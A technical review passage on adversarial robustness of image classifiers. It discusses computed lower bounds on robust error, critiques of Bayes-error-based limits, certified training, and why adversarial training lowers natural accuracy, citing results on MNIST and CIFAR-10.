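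Two proposed algorithms compute the best robust accuracy. Both first list the sets of points whose neighbourhoods share a common input, building triples from overlapping pairs and larger sets from triples. This avoids most of the search when ε is small, because few pairs overlap. The first algorithm then solves the linear programme from the attacker's side, choosing how much weight to place on each set so that every data point's probability is accounted for.

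The second algorithm adapts Sinkhorn's method, a standard tool in optimal transport. It adds a term to the objective that favours spreading the weight over many sets. The solution then has a simple form with one adjustable number per data point. The algorithm repeatedly corrects these numbers for the class whose total weights are furthest from their targets, and a final rounding step makes the weights match the targets exactly. The result is a valid attack but not quite the best one, so the error computed from it can only underestimate the lowest possible error. With n points per class, the worst-case running time grows roughly as nᴸ, instead of nᴷ for all K classes.

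García Trillos and colleagues tested both on 100 images from each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pairs and triples gave nearly identical limits when the lowest possible error was below 30%. On a smaller problem with four classes of 50 images each, where they could include every overlap, pairs alone almost always gave the exact answer in that range. Sinkhorn's method gave somewhat lower errors than the linear programme but kept working at values of ε where the linear programme took too long.

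Above 30%, the pair constraints were less accurate, especially when the attacker could change every pixel by up to ε. A likely reason is that the neighbourhoods in that case are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point. Any three mutually conflicting points then behave like the triangle with a limit of 1/3, for which the pair constraints give 1/2.

### Limits for other losses

Networks do not learn by minimising the number of errors. They usually minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extend the method to this and other losses. For cross-entropy and an attacker limited to distance ε, the constraints on q stay the same and only the objective changes:

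minimise −Σ_v p_v · log q_v.

Suppose that two conflicting points have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The classifier with the fewest errors sets q to 1 for the more common point and 0 for the rarer one, which it always misclassifies. Its cross-entropy is therefore infinite. The lowest cross-entropy is 0.61, reached when q is 0.7 and 0.3. The old limit, an error of 0.3, is also a valid lower limit on cross-entropy, but it is only about half as high.

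A parameter α connects the two cases. The loss for each point is

−(q^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α),

which is 1 − q at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α approaches 1. The lowest possible loss rises with α. García Trillos and García Trillos calculated it for 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. At large ε with the pixel-by-pixel distance, their solver did not converge for cross-entropy but did for α = 0.75, which still gives a tighter limit on cross-entropy than counting errors. The paper also derives the optimal classifier for squared error. These results let engineers compare a network's adversarial training loss with the lowest possible value of that same loss, though so far only on very small samples.

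### From a sample to the true distribution

These calculations give exact values or valid limits for the images used, but on average they underestimate the lowest robust error possible on the distribution the images came from. Let f be the best robust classifier for the true distribution, with error L. On a random sample, the error of f averages L, and the best classifier for that sample does at least as well. The lowest possible error on a sample is therefore at most L on average. The limit for the digits 1, 4 and 7 at ε = 3 fits this pattern, rising from 8.77% with 1,000 training images per digit to 10.98% with the full training set, which has about six times as many.

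The difference can be extreme when inputs have many features. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with 101 features, if the attacker is limited to a Euclidean distance of 1, the true best robust accuracy is Φ(2.24 − 1), or about 89%. But two random inputs from opposite classes are typically about 15 apart, and they conflict only if they are at most 2 apart. Practically no sample that anyone could collect would contain a conflict, so the calculation would give a best robust accuracy of 100%. A calculated minimum error of zero on 50,000 photographs is therefore weak evidence that zero error is possible on photographs in general.

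The reverse inference is safer. If no classifier can get below 11% error on a large sample, the lowest possible error on the true distribution is very probably about 11% or higher.

A learner may also be unable to reach, from limited data, the best robust accuracy possible under the true distribution. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the best performance of any learning rule on Gaussian classes when it must estimate the mean from n examples. If each coordinate of the true mean varies around zero with variance 1/m, the best estimate has only n/(m + n) of that variance. When n = m, half the variance remains, and an attacker who can subtract a fixed amount from every coordinate then removes more of what is left.

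The error of about 60% on planes, birds and ships thus shows that adversarial training failed to fit its training images, but we can't tell from it how much of the error on new photographs is avoidable. The calculation also misses uncertainty in the labels, because each photograph normally appears in the sample once, with one label. At ε = 0 it therefore gives an error of zero even if the Bayes error is large, as with Zopf's one-member groups of graphs. Bounds that include this uncertainty need an estimate of the label distribution.

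## Bounds from label uncertainty when inputs may be perturbed slightly

Zhang and Sun work from the label distribution rather than from a sample with one label per input. They calculate how much small perturbations add to the Bayes error and use the result to derive limits on certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10, they give a limit of 67.49% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 2 on a 0–255 scale. The formula behind this figure does not give a limit that holds for every classifier, although their basic idea does.

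### Smearing each class over its neighbourhoods

Suppose that inputs vary continuously, and write p_l(x) = μ(x) · η_l(x) for the density of inputs with label l. Zhang and Sun smear this density by moving each input to a random point in its neighbourhood while keeping its label. The smeared density is

q_l(x) = average of p_l(x − u) over random shifts u of size at most ε.

They prove that smearing never lowers the Bayes error. For any x and any label l,

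q_l(x) ≤ average over u of max_k p_k(x − u),

because p_l is never larger than the largest of the class densities. This holds in particular for the label with the largest q_l(x). Now integrate both sides over all x. The left side becomes the best possible accuracy on the smeared data. Shifting a function doesn't change its integral, so the right side becomes the best possible accuracy on the original data, which is 1 minus the Bayes error. The result is unsurprising, since a random shift adds no information about the label.

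Zhang and Sun calculated how much the Bayes error increases in two artificial two-class problems in a plane when each coordinate can shift by up to 0.15. For Moons, two overlapping crescent-shaped clouds, the error rises from 8.54% to 9.24%. For Chan, whose densities vary more sharply, it rises from 5.39% to 9.66%, and in one region the most likely label changes.

Smearing the densities increases the Bayes error, and this larger error limits robust accuracy. The calculation involves no training, so it doesn't support their conclusion that certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove its answers robust, increases the Bayes error.

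### A limit for every classifier

Take any classifier f and any example (x, y). If f is robustly right about the example, it answers y at every point of the neighbourhood, so the share of the neighbourhood with the answer y is 1. If f is not robustly right, that share is still at least 0. Therefore

[f(z) = y for every z in T(x)] ≤ share of T(x) on which f answers y,

where the square bracket is 1 or 0, as before. Averaged over all examples, the left side is the robust accuracy of f, and the right side is its accuracy on the smeared data. Hence

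best robust accuracy ≤ 1 − Bayes error of the smeared data.

This limits robust accuracy, and therefore certified accuracy, to 90.76% on Moons and 90.34% on Chan.

Zhang and Sun make the stronger claim that optimising for robustness amounts to fitting the smeared distribution. In their proof, they write robust correctness as the share above, rounded down to a whole number, but then treat the expression as if it were not rounded. A small example shows that the claim is false. Inputs at −1, 0 and 1 occur with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and have labels 0, 1 and 0, and ε is 0.6. Each outer neighbourhood overlaps the middle one. The best classifier on the smeared data assigns both overlaps to label 1, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. It is then robustly correct only on the middle input, so its robust accuracy is 0.4. Assigning the overlaps to label 0 makes the classifier robustly correct on both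 outer inputs instead, which raises robust accuracy to 0.6.

The smeared Bayes error in this example is 0.1, so the limit is 0.9. This is valid but far above the true optimum of 0.6, because a random shift moves an outer input into an overlap only one time in six, whereas an attacker can always move it there. The proof also works if the shifts depend on the input and its label. For two labels, choosing the most harmful shifts gives the optimal attack from the conflict graph, and the limit becomes exact.

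### Counting every uncertain input as lost

Zhang and Sun also derive limits for a stricter standard of robustness, under which f must give the label of x throughout its neighbourhood and also match the label of every other example that can occur there. If x can occur with two different labels, f cannot match both, so they count the whole probability of x as error. They also count the whole probability of any input whose neighbourhood contains such an input.

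Ordinary robust accuracy gives partial credit for inputs with uncertain labels. If an input has label 1 with probability 0.9 and f predicts 1 throughout its neighbourhood, f is robustly correct on 90% of the examples at that input. In the earlier example with inputs a, b and c, all three labels are uncertain, so the strict limit is 0, but the best robust accuracy is 0.81 if their neighbourhoods don't overlap.

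Slight label noise has the same effect. Suppose one label in a thousand changes at random, whatever the input. Every input then has an uncertain label, so the strict limit drops to zero. But a classifier keeps at least 99.9% of its ordinary robust accuracy, because 99.9% of the labels stay the same.

One corollary gives a lower bound on the irreducible robustness error of K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error for K labels, or twice the Bayes error for two labels. This bound cannot hold for ordinary robust accuracy, because the lowest robust error at ε = 0 is exactly the Bayes error.

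The strict standard is also hard to measure. Zhang and Sun sampled examples around each test input and checked whether the network classified all of them correctly. Measured this way, accuracy fell from a certified 84.24% to below 0.00001% on Moons, from 73.78% to 41.66% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. But both classes in Moons have positive density everywhere, so with enough samples every neighbourhood contains examples of both labels, and any classifier scores zero. The falls on the image datasets may be smaller only because few examples lie close together. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large reductions may call for a different definition of robustness, and they give a separate formula for certified accuracy as researchers usually measure it.

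### The formula behind 67.49%

The calculation has three steps:

1. Smear the classes and give each input its most likely smeared label. Call the resulting classifier g.
2. Discard every input that lies within ε of an input to which g gives a different answer.
3. Add up the probability, under the smeared distribution, that g is right about the inputs that remain.

The result is the robust accuracy of one classifier, g, on inputs that have already moved by up to ε. The derivation does not rule out other classifiers doing better on the original inputs, and a simple example shows that they can. Let two equally likely inputs with different labels lie at 0 and 2.5 on a line, with ε = 1. Their neighbourhoods, from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5, don't overlap, so perfect robust accuracy is possible. After smearing, a quarter of the first input's shifted copies lie above 0.5, within 1 of some copies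 of the second input. The formula excludes these, along with a quarter of the second input's copies, and gives a supposed limit of 75%. This is too low because the formula applies the perturbation twice, first in the smearing and again in the test for robustness.

On Moons, the formula gives 85.72%. Ordinary training gave a network a natural accuracy of 91.23% and a certified accuracy of about 80%. Certified training lowered natural accuracy to 89.66% and raised certified accuracy to 84.24%. These figures support only the conclusion that the best robust accuracy on Moons lies between about 84.24%, which a network has reached, and 90.76%, the limit from the smeared Bayes error. Zhang and Sun make the stronger inference that there is little room for improvement.

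For CIFAR-10, the formula also needs an unknown density, which Zhang and Sun approximate with kernel density estimation. This method places a small bump of probability on each example and sums the bumps. The examples are extremely sparse, because each image has 3,072 colour values and each class has only 5,000 training images. If the bumps are narrow, the classes hardly overlap and the formula gives a value near 100%. Widening the bumps increases the overlap and lowers the value. In Bhagoji and colleagues' calculation for cats and horses, conflicts between images forced no error until ε reached about 0.2, which is about 25 times 2/255. The overlap behind the 67.49% must therefore come largely from how the estimate fills the space between photographs. Real photographs may also fill some of that space, but the sample is too sparse to determine how much.

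### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Zhang and Sun defend the 67.49% figure by pointing to slow progress in certified accuracy. They report that the best certified accuracy at the same perturbation size rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They also cite drops in accuracy of up to 60% from certified training at 8/255. But certified accuracy depends on both the data and what a verifier can prove, so slow progress is weak evidence of a limit that no classifier can pass.

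Accuracy under attack gives stronger evidence against the figure. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a testing framework, lists ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness. The strongest of these, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 70.69% at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy at 2/255 is at least as high as at 8/255, because every perturbation of at most 2/255 is also a perturbation of at most 8/255. If the attacks found nearly all its weaknesses, the network exceeds the supposed limit by about three points, even against perturbations up to four times as large. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that this network ranks only fifth on the leaderboard.

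Attack tests can overstate robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a lighter version of the leaderboard's test, with one fewer attack and a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about half a point higher. For the 67.49% figure to hold, however, the standard attacks would have to miss much more. On at least 3% of the test images, they would have to miss a harmful change of at most 2/255 even though they could search up to 8/255, which is possible but unlikely.

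*VanillaBench* (2026) gives a lower range for robust networks at 8/255, with 27% to 64% accuracy under attack and 82% to 94% on unaltered images. Its highest accuracy under attack is below 70.69%, so it either leaves out some of the strongest networks or measures them differently. The lower range doesn't weaken the comparison, because one network above a limit refutes that limit.

Certified accuracy lags behind partly because the networks that best resist attacks are hard to verify. De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Exact verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

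Certified training makes a network easier to verify. The usual tool is interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, a range that each unit's output cannot leave. The calculation is fast, but the ranges can be too wide because it treats a unit's inputs as if they varied independently. For example, if a unit subtracts a value from a copy of itself, the result is always 0, but if the value can vary by ε either way, the method gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. Training a network to pass verification with such wide ranges reduces its natural accuracy. However, tighter ranges usually work less well in training, because they make the loss less smooth.

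Newer methods mix this pessimistic loss with the optimistic one from adversarial training, whose search may miss the worst perturbation. De Palma adds a "teacher", an adversarially trained network whose internal features the certifiable network learns to imitate. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their training loss is

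(1 − α) · (mismatch between the network's answer under attack and the teacher's answer on the unaltered input) + α · (worst-case loss from the intervals),

where α sets the balance. They report the best certified accuracy on several benchmarks for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative values. In a like-for-like comparison, imitating output probabilities gave a certified accuracy up to 5.4 points higher than imitating features.

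These gains come from changes in training on the same images, so at least part of the earlier shortfall was due to the training algorithms. The best certifiable networks still give up more accuracy for the same robustness than adversarially trained ones do. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses a network's accuracy under attack as an upper bound on its certified accuracy, but this bound is specific to each network.

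Zhang and Sun's limits seem to have attracted little direct criticism. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) cites both of their papers on the subject, but it is about altering training data so that models cannot learn from it.

### When most of a neighbourhood must agree

Zhang and Sun (2024) relax the requirement that every point of the neighbourhood receive the same answer in a sequel, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*. A classifier is probabilistically robust at x if its answer there is correct and at most a share κ of the neighbourhood gets a different answer. The tolerance κ is below 1/2, and their experiments mostly use 0.1.

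Raising κ never lowers the best attainable accuracy, because an input that meets a strict tolerance also meets a looser one. At κ = 0 the requirement is essentially ordinary robustness, and for any κ accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the Bayes error.

Zhang and Sun argue that the best classifier assigns each input the most common prediction in its neighbourhood, and that this voting always improves probabilistic robust accuracy. Their proof compares two predictions at a single input while holding the surrounding predictions fixed. When voting is applied to every input, the surrounding predictions change too, and probabilistic robust accuracy can fall. Suppose all the data lie at the centre of a disc-shaped neighbourhood in a plane and have label A. A classifier predicts A on a smaller disc that covers exactly 90% of the neighbourhood and B elsewhere, so it just meets the tolerance of 0.1. At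 the edge of the smaller disc, the prediction is B on more than half of the surrounding area, so voting shrinks the disc. The classifier then predicts A on less than 90% of the neighbourhood, and its probabilistic robust accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

In their experiments, voting over the classifier's predictions at 100 random points around each input raised accuracy for all three training methods on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy rose from 76.07% to 81.38% for a network trained on randomly altered images, but only from 90.63% to 90.77% for one trained specifically for probabilistic robustness.

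The sequel's main result is that probabilistic robustness at size ε implies ordinary robustness at a smaller size,

r = ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)),

for n features and an attacker who can change each of them by up to ε. The published proof relies on the voting rule, but the limit on accuracy also follows from the conflict graph, by an argument that is not in the paper. Suppose that x has answer A on all but a share κ of its neighbourhood, and x′ has answer B on all but a share κ of its own. Every point in the overlap disagrees with at least one of the two, so the overlap can fill at most a share 2κ of either neighbourhood. This forces x and x′ to be at least 2r apart. The inputs that a classifier gets probabilistically right therefore don't conflict at any perturbation size below r, and some classifier is robustly right about all of them at that size.

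When κ = 0.1, r is 0.55ε in two dimensions but about 0.0005ε for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. At ε = 2/255, r is about a thousandth of one colour step. Stored colour values are whole numbers, so two different images always differ by at least one step, and the only remaining conflicts are between identical images with different labels. For photographs, this argument therefore gives no limit below 1 minus the Bayes error.

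Yet Zhang and Sun's calculated limit for CIFAR-10 is only about 91%, within 0.2 points of the best network they tested. Such a low value must come from the density estimate or from the formula they apply at the reduced size r. The formula has a flaw similar to the earlier one, because it discards every smeared input that lies within reach of two labels, even if one of them is very rare. Suppose an input at 0 has label A and probability 0.99, another at 0.1 has label B and probability 0.01, and the perturbation size is 1. A classifier that always answers A has a robust accuracy of 99%, but the formula gives a limit of 5%.

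The same experiments provide another check on the 67.49%. A network that is probabilistically robust on 90.77% of images, with a tolerance of 0.1, correctly classifies at least 0.9 × 90.77%, or 81.7%, of the smeared images. So, apart from sampling error, the smeared Bayes error at 2/255 is at most 18.3%, and the valid limit from smearing is at least 81.7%.

Probabilistic robustness suits random disturbances such as sensor noise. It protects much less against an attacker, who may find the tenth of the neighbourhood where the classifier is allowed to fail.

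### Human uncertainty and the shape of errors

Zhang and Evans (2022), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, estimate a limit on robustness by assuming that a classifier makes some mistakes on unaltered inputs and measuring how many other inputs lie close to those mistakes. An attacker succeeds on any input within ε of E, the set of misclassified inputs. They compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input, so a classifier that is right everywhere is also perfectly robust. Their measure agrees with ordinary robust accuracy as long as small changes preserve the true label.

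Earlier work bounded robust accuracy by searching for the set E that has probability at least α and the fewest inputs within ε of it. If a classifier's error rate is at least α, its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of inputs farther than ε from E. But the search ignores labels, so the best E can be a set that no sensible learner would misclassify. For two spherical Gaussian clouds, E lies at the far end of one cloud, where the label is clearest, whereas real classifiers err mostly near the boundary between the clouds.

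Zhang and Evans therefore require E to contain images that people find ambiguous. They use the CIFAR-10H votes and define the label uncertainty of an image x with assigned label c as

1 − η_c(x) + max over l ≠ c of η_l(x).

If 80% of people choose the assigned label and 15% choose the most popular alternative, the uncertainty is 0.35. It is 0 if everyone chooses the assigned label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. The average is below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassify. Zhang and Evans therefore require E to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

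For perturbations of size 8/255 and a natural error of at least 8%, the label-uncertainty bound on robust accuracy is about 82%. Ignoring the labels gives a bound of 90%. The best network at the time reached 66% robust accuracy, and the 70.69% reported in *Auto-ART* is still well below 82%.

The 82% limit is an estimate for classifiers that make errors like those of current ones. It does not cover networks with a lower natural error, and *VanillaBench* already lists robust networks with a natural accuracy of up to 94%. The search for E is also a heuristic that covers the space with boxes one at a time, and it uses only half of the 10,000 test images. A better search might find a set of errors with fewer inputs nearby, which would raise the limit, so 82% may be too low even for the classifiers it is meant to cover.

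Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may be a more fundamental cause of vulnerability than the geometry of the inputs alone. They also let a robust network decline to classify the 2% of images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. On the remaining images, natural accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. Robust accuracy would have reached 60.7% if the network had been wrong under attack on every declined image, so it had been right on about 15% of them. Those images are hard, but there are too few of them to explain much of the network's 40% robust error. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1, so most of the network's failures under attack must involve images that people label with little disagreement.

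## Why adversarial training lowers natural accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered photographs than ordinarily trained networks do. In an early CIFAR-10 experiment from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, ordinary training gave a natural accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% when the attacker could change every colour value by up to 2/255, and to 79.6% at 8/255. Under some explanations, this loss is a property of the data that no training method could avoid, while under others it results from limited data or the way networks learn.

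### Natural error and boundary error

An attack succeeds on an input if the classifier is already wrong about it, or if the classifier is right but changes its answer somewhere within ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use "boundary error" for the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies this close to a change of answer. An input cannot be both right and wrong, so

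robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Ordinary training is designed to minimise only natural error. Adversarial training is designed to minimise the sum of natural error and boundary error, so an extra point of natural error is worthwhile if it removes more than a point of boundary error. Adversarial training can therefore lower natural accuracy even with unlimited data and a perfect search.

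Zhang and colleagues use the example mentioned at the start, a number line with alternating labels. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the line is divided into an even number of intervals of length ε.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every interval | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same label everywhere | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here, because none can be robustly correct on both a point with label 0 and the point with label 1 exactly ε to its right.

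Zhang and colleagues built the training method TRADES on this split. With labels coded as −1 and 1 and f(x) as the network's score, TRADES minimises the average of

φ(f(x) · y) + max over z in T(x) of φ(f(x) · f(z) / λ),

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The term with y penalises wrong answers, and the maximum penalises scores that change sign within the neighbourhood. In the interval example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that is right on every interval, and a λ close to 0 leads to the constant one.

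### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

The interval example is contrived because its labels alternate at exactly the scale of the attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* derives a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from a more natural distribution. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean s · y and variance 1.

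With d = 10,000 weak features and s = 0.03, one weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sign of their average is right with probability Φ(s√d) = Φ(3), or about 99.9%. An attacker who can change every feature by 2s, here 0.06, can subtract 2s · y from each weak feature. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label, and the sign of their average is right only about 0.1% of the time.

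The paper proves that in this setting a classifier with natural accuracy 1 − γ has a robust accuracy of at most γp/(1 − p). Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples with x₁ = y, and B its error rate on unaltered examples with x₁ = −y, both averaged over the two labels. Then

γ = pA + (1 − p)B.

1. Suppose that x₁ = y and the attacker reverses the weak features. The result looks like an unaltered example with label −y and a misleading strong feature. Answering y is right for the altered example but would be an error on the unaltered one, so the classifier does it with probability B.
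2. Suppose instead that x₁ = −y. After the attack, every feature looks as it does in an unaltered example with label −y and a correct strong feature. The classifier answers y with probability A.
3. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pB + (1 − p)A. Because p is at least 1/2, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times (1 − p)B + pA, which is γ.

For p = 0.95 the limit is steep:

| Natural accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
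|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches 95% on both measures. Choosing at random between that classifier and one that averages the weak features gives results very close to the other rows. Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one can therefore reach any point along this limit but not exceed it.

More data would not help, since the derivation holds for every classifier, but the training objective still matters. The paper considers linear classifiers with a standard loss, slightly more informative weak features (s of at least 4/√d) and p of at most 0.975. Ordinary training then gives a natural accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and its natural and robust accuracy are both p.

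### Features the attacker cannot change

The limit assumes that the attacker can alter every weak feature. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) considers the case where the attacker cannot alter k of them. The average of those k features gives the correct label with probability Φ(s√k), with or without an attack. (The paper prints the inverse of Φ by mistake.) If s = 0.1, protecting 900 features is enough for 99.9% accuracy. If s = 0.03, as above, all 10,000 must be protected to reach the same accuracy.

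Partial protection still helps, because a classifier can combine the protected features with x₁. With s = 0.03 and about 3,000 protected features, their average is right 95% of the time, as often as x₁. Weighting the two optimally gives an accuracy of 98.3%, which no permitted change lowers. This calculation is not in the paper, and it contradicts the paper's revised limit, which replaces p with Φ(s√k). That formula would limit a classifier with 98.3% natural accuracy to a robust accuracy of about 32%.

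Protection has to come from limits on what attackers can do in practice. Stickers can change how a stop sign looks to a camera, but a laser scan still shows its octagonal shape. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore use one classifier to recognise the shape and another to choose among signs of that shape.

CIFAR-10 has no laser scans, so an adversarially trained network first separated living things from objects, and a separate network then handled each group. This raised natural accuracy from 83.7% with a single network to 85.4%, and robust accuracy from 38.8% to 45.5%. But a single network in a published benchmark had already reached 84.0% and 44.7%, so much of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. On MNIST, a similar split lowered both natural and robust accuracy.

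### Image classes are far apart, at least in samples

In both theoretical examples, inputs with different labels can lie within 2ε of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (not the Yang and colleagues who studied small rotations) tested whether this also happens in image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any colour value. One of the collections, Restricted ImageNet, groups some classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into a few broad ones.

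| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

All these distances exceed 2ε once we exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images in the last two datasets.

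If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class withstands every change smaller than r, because the changed input is still closest to its original class. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this in which the classifier's scores also change slowly around the data. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

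They acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the full distribution, but this weakens their conclusion more than they allow, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes. A sample from the distribution with 10,000 weak features would pass the same test, since any two of its examples almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature. Yet a classifier with 99% natural accuracy on that distribution cannot have a robust accuracy above 19%.

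Their training results are better evidence of an algorithmic cause. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and about 93% under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network came close to being both accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but not on new ones.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, adding dropout to one setting of TRADES raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and natural accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, still below the 96.7% natural accuracy of ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to a stronger setting of TRADES raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% but hardly changed natural accuracy.

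Network size also affected the trade-off. On MNIST, the strongest setting of TRADES gave a small network a natural accuracy of 97.5% and a robust accuracy of 93.7%. A larger network reached 99.6% and 98.7%. Ordinary training gave the larger network a natural accuracy of 99.5%, so TRADES did not lower natural accuracy at that size.

### Too few examples

If limited data causes the loss of natural accuracy, more training examples should reduce it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) found that the gap in natural accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the training set grew.

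*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* had reported a different trend. Adversarial training raised natural accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but the gain became a loss as the training set grew. The two findings are compatible if the loss first grows with more data and later shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work that predicts this pattern for weak attacks, but predicts that the loss from strong attacks persists even with unlimited data.

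Extra training examples can increase a model's error even when their labels are correct, as a small regression problem adapted from one by Raghunathan and colleagues shows. Suppose that the true value is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, and that x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances 1 and 10. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit its data, and has no relevant examples, sets both weights to 0, for a mean squared error of 1. Now add one example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 1/2 and 1/2, and the mean squared error rises to (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75. The example halved the error in θ₁ but created an equal error in θ₂, which counts ten times as much because x₂ has ten times the variance. A further example in a different direction would determine both weights and remove the error.

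Adversarial training also adds many correctly labelled examples, all close to the original ones. Without enough data, fitting them can distort the classifier's predictions on inputs farther away.

Raghunathan and colleagues use robust self-training to counter the drop in natural accuracy. They first train an ordinary network and use it to label a large set of unlabelled images. They then train a new network robustly on the original and newly labelled images together. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the resulting predictor has no more natural error than the ordinary one, and that its robust error is equally low. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 500,000 unlabelled photographs and perturbations of up to 8/255.

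| Training | Natural | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra photographs recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of natural accuracy lost to adversarial training and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. The method needs no recorded labels for the extra images, so synthetic images could also work if they resemble real photographs closely enough.

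These figures also show that the networks were not on a fixed frontier like the one in the example with weak features. Robust self-training reached a robust accuracy of 58.5% at a natural accuracy of 91.8%. Choosing at random between the ordinary network and the one in the last row, in proportions that give the same natural accuracy, would yield a robust accuracy of about 39%.

### Rare and mislabelled images

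Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, attribute part of the drop in natural accuracy to training images that adversarially trained networks fail to learn. Some of these images are mislabelled, and failing to learn them does no harm. Others are correctly labelled but unusual, such as a rare kind of cat. If the training set contains only one such cat, a network can't distinguish it from a labelling mistake. Test sets contain similar rare images, so a network that fails to learn the rare training images loses natural accuracy.

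To test this, Sanyal and colleagues used estimates of how much training on an image raises a network's chance of classifying it correctly. The estimates were higher than average for the images that adversarial training failed to learn. The researchers also found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one got wrong. They picked these pairs by hand, so it remains unclear how much of the accuracy loss has this cause.

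A more controlled test used MNIST with random labels on 15% of the training set. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 9,000 images had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine tenths of them.

Fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable, because an attacker can move a correctly classified image towards a mislabelled neighbour. Suppose that inputs fall into N equally likely clusters, each with a single correct label and small enough to fit in a ball of radius ε/2. Each training label is wrong with probability ρ. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a classifier that fits all m training labels has a robust accuracy of zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

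m ≥ (N/ρ) · ln(N/δ).

All inputs in a cluster lie within ε of each other, and with enough examples, every cluster is very likely to contain a mislabelled one. With 100 clusters and 10% noise, 7,600 examples give a 95% probability of this. Natural accuracy can stay close to 100%, since the classifier might be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

The same pattern appeared in a network trained to distinguish one image of a 0 from one image of a 1, each with random pixel noise added. Over a range of label noise rates, the network's natural error stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply.

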